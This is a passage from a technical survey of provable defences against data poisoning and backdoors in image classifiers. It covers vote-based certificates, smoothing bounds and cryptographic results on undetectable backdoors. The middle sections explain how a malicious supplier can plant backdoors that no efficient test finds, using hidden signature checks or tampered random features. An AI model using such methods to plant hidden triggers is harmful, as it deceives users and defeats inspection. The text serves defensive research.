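Levine and Feizi divided the training labels among many networks and had the networks vote, to defend against attackers who can change only labels. Because the images are unaltered, every network can learn from all of them without labels, and needs labels only for its own part. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.02% accurate and provably withstood 392 false labels for half of the test images. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains tighter certificates by calculating how many false labels each network can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. It finds that a few robust networks can give stronger guarantees than a very large number of small ones. Neither result covers an ordinary backdoor, in which the attacker also adds a trigger to the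 images.

### When the test image also carries a trigger

The voting proof works for any test image, including one with a trigger. The defender computes the certificate from the votes on the triggered image. If the attacker has made no more changes to the training data than the certificate allows, training on the clean data would have given the same answer for that triggered image.

A certificate that a limited amount of poisoning cannot change a prediction does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the additional assumption needed, that the trigger would fail against a model trained without poison. A sticker that covers the whole stop sign violates this assumption, and so does an adversarial patch like the one that made a network classify a banana as a toaster. The defender also cannot reuse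 a certificate computed on the clean image, because the trigger may change some votes by itself, reducing the margin and the amount of poisoning the certificate covers.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give a stronger guarantee, which covers the poisoned data and the test-time trigger together:

g(triggered image, poisoned data) = g(original image, clean data)

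The guarantee has four separate limits: the number of altered training images, the size of the change to each, the change to its label, and the size of the change to the test image. For each vote, the program draws a random sample of training images, adds noise to them and to the test image, and trains a network. Sampling leaves out most of the poisoned images, and the noise hides the changes in the rest.

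The simplest version of the calculation bounds how much the attack can change any class's share of the vote:

τ = Σ_s Pr[s] · ( 2Φ( √(s·ε_train² + ε_test²) / 2σ ) − 1 )

Pr[s] is the probability that a sample contains s poisoned images, and ε_train and ε_test are the largest L2 changes to a training image and to the test image. Suppose the attacker has altered 1% of the data, each sample has 100 images, ε_train = ε_test = 0.5 and σ = 1. A sample contains one poisoned image on average, and τ is about 0.27. The attack can take at most 27 percentage points from the winner and give at most 27 to the runner-up, so a class that leads 80% to 20% still wins.

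Without sampling, all 500 poisoned images in a set the size of CIFAR-10 would count. The square root would be about 11 instead of roughly 0.7, τ would be almost 1, and the proof would cover nothing. Noise with σ = 1 would ruin most photographs. Rose and Oprea used σ = 0.35 in one CIFAR-10 experiment. Their measures of difference also give larger certificates than this simple version.

Their clearest result comes from distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens. With 2% of the training images poisoned, about 260 of 13,007, certified accuracy stayed above 45%, whereas RAB's became trivial once more than 0.5% were poisoned. Each change to an image could have a length of up to 1, enough to turn one grey-scale pixel from black to white, as in the first backdoor that Gu and colleagues built. The labels had to stay correct.

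The 45% figure is modest because this task has only two classes. A program that always answered "one" would be certified against every attack and right about half the time. Unlike that program, the smoothed classifier learns the task, but the result is far from a practical defence. On CIFAR-10, the limit on each change was 0.5, less than a third of the change made by turning a single pixel from black to white, so the proof does not cover the usual patches.

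Limiting the size of the changes helps only when they are small. On MNIST, without a test-time trigger, the certificate was much larger than bagging's when each poisoned image could change by 1, but nearly the same when it could change by 2. Adding noise to the labels helped only in the two-class tasks. The method also takes a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

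*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) takes another approach, connecting the mathematics of differential privacy to that of certificates. Differentially private training did little to stop backdoors in the experiments described earlier, which suggests that proofs based on differential privacy may also be limited to a small number of poisoned images.

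### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these certificates assume that the defender runs the training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a malicious supplier who trains the network and delivers it to the user. They proved, with two constructions, that such a supplier can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect with a realistic amount of computation, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

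The first works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which the holder of a secret key can attach to a message and anyone can check, but nobody else can forge. The supplier alters the network so that it gives the wrong answer when the fine details of an image contain a valid signature of the rest of the image, and otherwise behaves normally. The supplier can then turn any picture into a trigger by slightly changing its pixels to include a signature. A user who can only submit images and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one image on which the altered network differs from the original.

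If the supplier plants such a backdoor in an adversarially robust network, the altered network gives the same answers as the original on every image a tester can find, so it passes every robustness test that relies on queries. Yet the supplier can change the prediction for any image by altering the image slightly. AutoAttack and similar tests could not reveal this weakness in any feasible amount of time.

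The signature check is still part of the network, so a user who examines the parameters might notice it. The second construction hides the backdoor even from a user who has the complete network and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random waves

φᵢ(x) = cos( 2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) )

and training adjusts only the layer on top. Normally the vectors gᵢ are random. The supplier instead chooses them so that, for a secret direction s, each ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an image then shifts every wave by half a cycle, which reverses its sign, and a two-class prediction based on a weighted sum of these waves changes to the other class.

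To find the backdoor, the user would have to distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones. Cryptographers believe this problem, called continuous learning with errors, is infeasible to solve, because a solution would also solve hard problems about lattices. The supplier only has to tamper with the random numbers, without poisoning the data or changing how the top layer is trained.

The second construction also limits what certification can achieve. In the backdoored network, nearly every image has a harmful change of length ‖s‖, so a valid method must not certify these images against changes of that size. If an efficient method did certify them for honestly trained networks of this type, its results would reveal the backdoor. No efficient method can detect the backdoor, so any efficient, valid certification method must also fail to certify these images for the honest networks.

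The signature construction works with a modern network, but only if the supplier can add components to it and the user does not inspect them. The Fourier construction withstands inspection, but it applies to a network with only one hidden layer, whose features are not learned from the data. Neither construction helps an attacker who can only poison some images while the defender chooses the random numbers and runs the training. Both are reasons for caution about empirical repair methods, but they do not show that backdoors triggered by ordinary stickers or overlays are undetectable.

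### Removing or blocking a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* notes that randomised smoothing at test time may happen to remove cryptographic backdoors. Random noise added to a signed image would usually destroy the signature.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that a backdoor can be removed when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. For example, a linear rule h satisfies h(x) = h(x + r) − h(r) for every r. If a supplied model f may have a backdoor at x, the user picks a random r and computes f(x + r) − f(r) instead of f(x). If x + r and r each look random, the attacker cannot have prepared the model to fail on those particular inputs. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, this calculation gives a wrong result at most 2%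 of the time, and repeating it with other values of r makes an error less likely.

The theorems cover rules that are close to linear or polynomial, and functions dominated by a small number of wave-like components. The user needs no access to the model's parameters, but the method depends on the task having such a structure, and recognising photographs is not known to have one. For example, adding a random image to a picture of a cat, classifying the sum and subtracting the prediction for the random image does not produce the class "cat".

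In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied which kinds of function can be defended against backdoors. In their model, an attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one trigger input but almost the same everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker may choose the distribution of inputs, but the trigger is drawn from it at random, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could pick one that the defender has no way to recognise.

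If the defender has unlimited computation, its chances depend on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A class is then defendable under essentially the same conditions as it is learnable from examples. If computation is limited, any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For the class of all circuits of reasonable size, Christiano and colleagues used cryptographic obfuscation to show that no efficient defence works in every case.

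This theory fits image classifiers poorly. Bounds based on VC dimension are usually too loose to be useful for large networks, which can represent a very wide range of functions. The trigger in this game is also a single, randomly drawn input, whereas an attacker using a sticker chooses the pattern and can put it on any picture. The negative result shows that no defence can work for all possible circuits, but the networks people actually train may still be defensible.

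*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* proves that every learnable task allows at least one of three things:

- **A watermark:** the owner trains a network with a hidden backdoor and can later prove ownership with special inputs. Someone who copies the network can neither recognise these inputs nor answer them correctly.
- **A defence:** the defender trains an accurate network that either answers an attacker's inputs mostly correctly or detects that it is under attack.
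- **A transferable attack:** an attacker creates inputs that look like ordinary ones but fool every network that a defender with similar resources could train.

The proof treats watermarking as a game between an owner who plants a backdoor and a copier who tries to neutralise it. If the copier can usually win, the same strategy yields a defence. If not, either the owner has a working watermark or the inputs are hard for everyone, which makes them a transferable attack. The theorem gives a defence only against attackers with roughly the square root of the defender's computing resources. Against an attacker who can perform a million operations, a defender would need about a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

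The paper also constructs a task with a transferable attack, with half of the inputs encrypted. The attacker encrypts a point close to the boundary between the classes, where networks often make mistakes, and the defender cannot tell that the point is unusual because it is encrypted. This task allows several correct outputs for one input, so it falls slightly outside the main theorem. For tasks of limited VC dimension, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computation, and some of these tasks also allow a watermark against weak opponents.

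The theorem does not establish which of the three possibilities holds for photographs. It also covers only attacks that look like ordinary inputs, so it may not cover a bright yellow square on a stop sign. In its definition of a defence, the defender trains on clean examples and faces an attacker only afterwards. Even a proof that image classification allows such a defence would therefore not show that training on poisoned data is safe.
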